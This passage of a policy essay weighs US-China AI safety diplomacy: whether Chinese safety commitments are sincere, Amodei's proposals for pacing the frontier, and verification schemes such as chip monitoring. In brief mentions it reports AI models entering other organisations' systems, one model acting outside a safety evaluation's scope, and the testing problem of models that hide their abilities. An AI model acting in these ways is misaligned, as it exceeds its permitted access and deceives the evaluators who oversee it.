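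Doves add that American companies miss commitments too. Several non-Chinese signatories of the Seoul text were late or silent, and some of the worst accidents have involved American companies. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that got into other organisations' systems during 2026. It also reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 acted outside the intended scope of a safety evaluation. A hawk who treats a missed deadline as proof that Chinese companies are insincere would have to say the same about several American ones.

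This comparison removes a double standard, but it doesn't make any Chinese promise more credible, because American and Chinese companies can both be engaged in cheap talk. American companies also face more outside pressure, including lawsuits, investigations by state attorneys general and a free press. The Center for American Progress notes that the federal government has even restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI under a secret framework, while exempting Chinese open models.

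The fourth argument is that talks produce information even if neither side trusts the other. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that several former American officials made this case in July 2026. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, called dialogue a form of "self-preservation" because it shows Americans where Chinese AI is going, what has worked and what has failed.

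Chu also said that without talks America would lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. That argument may persuade hawks in Washington, but Chinese officials can read it too, and they will say less in a meeting meant to find their weak points. By Farrell and Rabin's reasoning, the talks can be informative only where interests overlap. A Chinese tester might explain how to catch a model that hides its abilities, since both countries want to know, but would have no reason to reveal which Chinese power grid is easiest to attack.

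Thorbecke more modestly wants each government to learn what the other fears and how it is responding, so that neither uses suspicion as an excuse for recklessness. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom she quotes, warns that leaders will otherwise "assume the worst" about each other. This is a good argument if the truth is better than the worst case. But if Americans learned that several Chinese laboratories barely test their models, they might race harder.

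### Amodei and others who fit neither camp

Amodei fears both an AI catastrophe and a Chinese lead. He told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China" (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). At Davos in January 2026, he compared selling American AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Harvey, 2026, *Anthropic CEO*). In an essay the same month, he called China an autocracy with a high-tech surveillance state and the country most likely to overtake America in AI (summarised in Axios, 2026, *Behind the Curtain*). He named AI companies, including by implication his own, as the next tier of risk.

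Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposes three steps. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei also asked Washington to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. The People's Daily article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes a passage in which he expected such measures to widen America's lead considerably over the next three to five years.

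Amodei sees America's lead as time it can use for safety work. If American developers are twelve months ahead, they can delay a model by four months and still lead by eight, but if they are only three months ahead, the same delay puts them behind. Anthropic wanted a lead of 12 to 24 months and argued that talks with China would be most productive if America had a large advantage. The actual gap may be smaller. A November headline in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put it at up to nine months.

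China has little reason to like Amodei's plan. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how Beijing would react if America gained an overwhelming advantage, and considers the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A government that expects to stay permanently in second place might refuse any limits and put everything into catching up, or it might accept a deal that slowed the leader. Amodei's plan depends on China accepting such a deal, and nobody knows which reaction is more likely.

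Amodei doubted in June that China would act responsibly in a pause, but 6abc's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI* quotes him as wanting to "at least try", provided that all the relevant players agreed and others could verify it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still wanted coordination with China alongside firm export controls, and he welcomed the new incident channel. He would keep the chip controls and verify China's compliance whether or not Beijing sounded sincere, so the Chinese statements make little difference to his policy.

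Scott Alexander also wants America to stay ahead but thinks hawks worry about the wrong thing. In his Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he estimates that the safety rules then under discussion would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model. If America had ten times China's computing power, it could still train a model about 9.8 times as large. Selling China advanced chips, by contrast, could cut America's advantage to about two to one. Alexander also thinks that if America takes safety seriously, Chinese officials who want to do the same might gain influence.

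If those figures are right, America can bear the burden of basic testing and disclosure whatever China does, so that decision doesn't depend on whether Chinese promises are sincere. But the figures cover fairly light rules. Delaying each new model by several months would be a much heavier burden, and China's response would then matter a great deal.

### One record, two readings

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 led people who agreed on how impressive it was to different conclusions about policy. Amodei wrote that it made export controls "even more existentially important", in a passage that the newsletter ChinaTalk quoted in an interview. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that the same Chinese advances made collaboration the rational response. DeepSeek's success could support either view, because a stronger rival is both more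 dangerous to ignore and harder to beat.

CnAISDA still seems to have no staff or budget of its own. A hawk sees in this a government that spends heavily on AI but won't pay for a small office. A dove can reply, as Carnegie's Singer and colleagues did in 2025, that such a body can grow later.

The dove's reply has become weaker with time. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone began with even odds that Beijing was serious about frontier risks. If they thought a serious government was 70% likely to leave such a body without resources in its first few months, and an indifferent one 90% likely, the chance that Beijing was serious would fall only from 50% to 44%. If they thought a serious government was only 40% likely to leave it that way for almost two years, and an indifferent one still 90% likely, the chance would fall to 31%. However, a government could be serious but prefer to work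 through other institutions, such as its standards committees.

Hawks and doves also disagree about why China has no binding rules on frontier risks. Hawks think the omission is deliberate, since Beijing already makes developers test for forbidden content. Chinese pledges and standards have often become law, so doves think the process is just at an early stage. The hawks' account explains the present better, but the doves' is a prediction that could still prove right.

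People who agree on how likely Beijing is to be sincere can still recommend different policies, because some proposals make sense at much lower odds than others. Suppose America would gain 20 from an incident channel if Beijing were serious and lose 1 if it were not. The channel is worth having if there is even a 5% chance that Beijing is serious. Now suppose America loosened chip controls in return for a safety promise, gaining 20 if Beijing were serious but losing 60 if it were not. That trade would require a 75% chance. Someone who put the chance at 30% should support the channel and oppose the trade.

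### What each camp should expect next

If the two camps really disagree about Beijing's intentions, they should also expect different things to happen.

| Development to watch | If the hawks are right | If the doves are right |
|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Meets when foreigners visit and stays without resources | Gains staff, money or a role in testing models |
| China's filing standard | Adds more rules on content | Adds a test for a dangerous ability and blocks models that fail |
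| A Chinese open model that reaches the frontier | The developer releases it, or closes it only to earn more | The developer delays both the weights and its own service until it fixes a problem |
| Chip controls | Beijing loses interest in safety talks once it gets the chips it wants | The talks and the tests continue |
| The incident channel | Nobody answers, or Beijing uses it to complain | Beijing reports an accident that America would not have found |

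The test in the row on chip controls would be especially informative, because it would distinguish Chinese concern about AI from a desire for chips. It would also be risky, since America might not be able to recover its advantage if the hawks were right. China's behaviour after taking the lead would be similarly informative, because it would no longer have a rival ahead of it to slow down.

Neither camp has said much about what would change its mind. Bessent came close when he said America can't pause because China won't. If he meant that literally, a Chinese pause that Americans could verify would remove his objection. The Center for American Progress suggests this optimistic reading but admits that American policy might not change at all. Anthropic says productive engagement depends mainly on an American lead, which no Chinese safety measure could provide.

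Among the doves, Elmgren, Singer and Guest argued in October 2025 that whether Chinese developers kept their own promises was a key sign of how seriously they took safety. The companies' compliance was poor then but has improved somewhat since, mainly because of DeepSeek's policy and commissioned assessment.

The Center for American Progress set five goals for the September talks: an emergency phone line, a definition of a genuine security threat, a working group with a date for its next meeting, a declaration that both countries would publish research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the presidents. By early December, the governments had agreed in principle to the phone line and announced one further round of talks. There was no public sign of the definition, the declaration or the joint statement.

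That result is disappointing for people who saw an opening. But the Center for American Progress had advised others to keep the dialogue alive if the governments refused to engage, in the hope that conditions would improve. This is reasonable because talks require few resources. But under this advice, the failure of talks can't count against holding them, just as no Chinese concession seems able to count against Anthropic's preference for a lead.

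### Chinese suspicion of American safety talk

Many people in China distrust American warnings much as American hawks distrust Chinese ones. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to ABC News. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry took the essay as further proof that America wants "technological hegemony". Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with CCTV, had already warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China, according to Thorbecke.

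Some of the criticism was careful. In the report republished by People's Daily, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggested that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that people should take the long-term risks seriously, but also that describing AI as decisive for national security turns an AI company into "strategic infrastructure" and raises its value. Xiao and Liu were applying the same test that hawks apply to China, which is whether somebody who did not believe the warning would have made it anyway.

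Some Americans share the suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. The Cold War comparison also appears outside China, in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, which had applied it to an earlier Amodei essay in June.

However, commercial interest doesn't explain everything Amodei did. Anthropic gave outside evaluators access to its work before any law required it. In November it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Amodei announced. It could not recover that time, though a company with a comfortable lead can give up six weeks more easily than one that is catching up. A Chinese analyst who ignored these steps would make the same mistake as a hawk who ignored the Shanghai laboratory's tests.

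Chinese officials also seem to have misjudged whom Amodei can speak for. Stan observes that the commerce ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. Trump had in fact rejected calls to slow AI development. An American who treats Andrew Yao's warnings as the Chinese government's position makes a similar mistake. The ministry's mistake was understandable, since Washington already had chip controls like those Amodei wanted and tightened them two months later.

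Zhang (2026) argues in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* that political analysts in Beijing look for the interests behind American statements and often miss how sincerely Americans hold their beliefs. Zhang once explained to a Chinese acquaintance who follows AI closely that Amodei wants America to deny China chips because he thinks AI will bring enormous power and democracies should therefore lead. The acquaintance found this almost too simple to be the real reason. Chinese engineers used to feel they had more in common with their American counterparts, and some are now furious.

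The DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote in a widely shared post that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The comparison is outrageous, but it has the same structure as Amodei's remark about North Korea. Liu also said he keeps doing work that he expects to destroy his own profession because other companies would build the same models if he stopped. Bessent gives the same reason for not pausing.

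In its August post, CCTV added that America should first prove that its rules bind its own companies and subject those companies to third-party audits. The Center for American Progress found that much of this was already happening, through state investigations and an Illinois law that will require independent audits from 2028. China doesn't yet require comparable audits of its frontier developers. Still, it is reasonable for Beijing to ask whether outsiders can see if a company keeps its promise, and Americans ask the same about China.

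### Agreements that do not depend on trust

A third group thinks the argument over China's sincerity matters less than it seems, because governments can base agreements on shared interests and verification. In the most ambitious version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and forbid dangerous research, while keeping today's safe applications available. Verification is central to their design because they assume the parties don't trust each other.

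Suppose a government would gain 50 by secretly breaking such an agreement and would lose 100 if others caught it. It should keep its word if the chance of being caught is above one in three, however cynical its leaders are. But if cheating would bring 500 because the winner expects to dominate the world, that chance must exceed five in six. Verification is therefore least likely to deter cheating when the prize is largest, which is another case of the power shift problem.

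The case for verification depends partly on how much either country would gain by getting ahead. Bessent has argued that a China with superintelligence could disable America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and dominate the United States permanently. Sheehan told Thompson that nuclear security specialists find this hard to accept. Sheehan thinks the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma but doubts that crossing some threshold would give either a decisive advantage. Moderately good inspections could be enough if he is right, but even very good ones might not be if Bessent is.

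Monitoring chips is the most obvious verification method, because training a frontier model takes many chips in one place. Even so, it is difficult. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* that Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power reached China despite American restrictions. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, that is roughly a million chips. A government that lost track of that many of its own country's chips would struggle to prove that a rival had no hidden data centre. Tags that report a chip's location, which Astral Codex Ten mentions as a likely future demand of safety campaigners, would help against both smuggling and secret training, but only new chips would have them.

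Sincerity still matters, because officials in Beijing have to want an agreement enough to let foreigners inspect a data centre, and inspectors can't easily detect a small team working on better algorithms. Chinese scientists accepted outside checks in principle when they signed the Venice statement, but no Chinese official is publicly known to have offered access to a particular laboratory.

Less ambitious proposals would start with work that both countries want anyway, so a hawk could support them without believing China's promises. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* recommends competing with China for the lead while cooperating on shared dangers such as biological weapons, and suggests that Trump's taste for deals could help. The German Marshall Fund expected little from the September summit but wanted the two governments to build communication channels before they needed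 them.

Embedded evaluators would allow a harder test of Chinese commitments. Anthropic has already let outside evaluators in, and Amodei writes that a White House accord encourages other American companies to do something similar. Washington could invite DeepSeek or Zhipu to accept evaluators from a neutral country, such as Singapore, on the terms that American companies accept. China would understandably worry about spying, so a refusal wouldn't prove indifference to safety. Acceptance would be much more informative, because a company that had done little testing would have a lot to hide.
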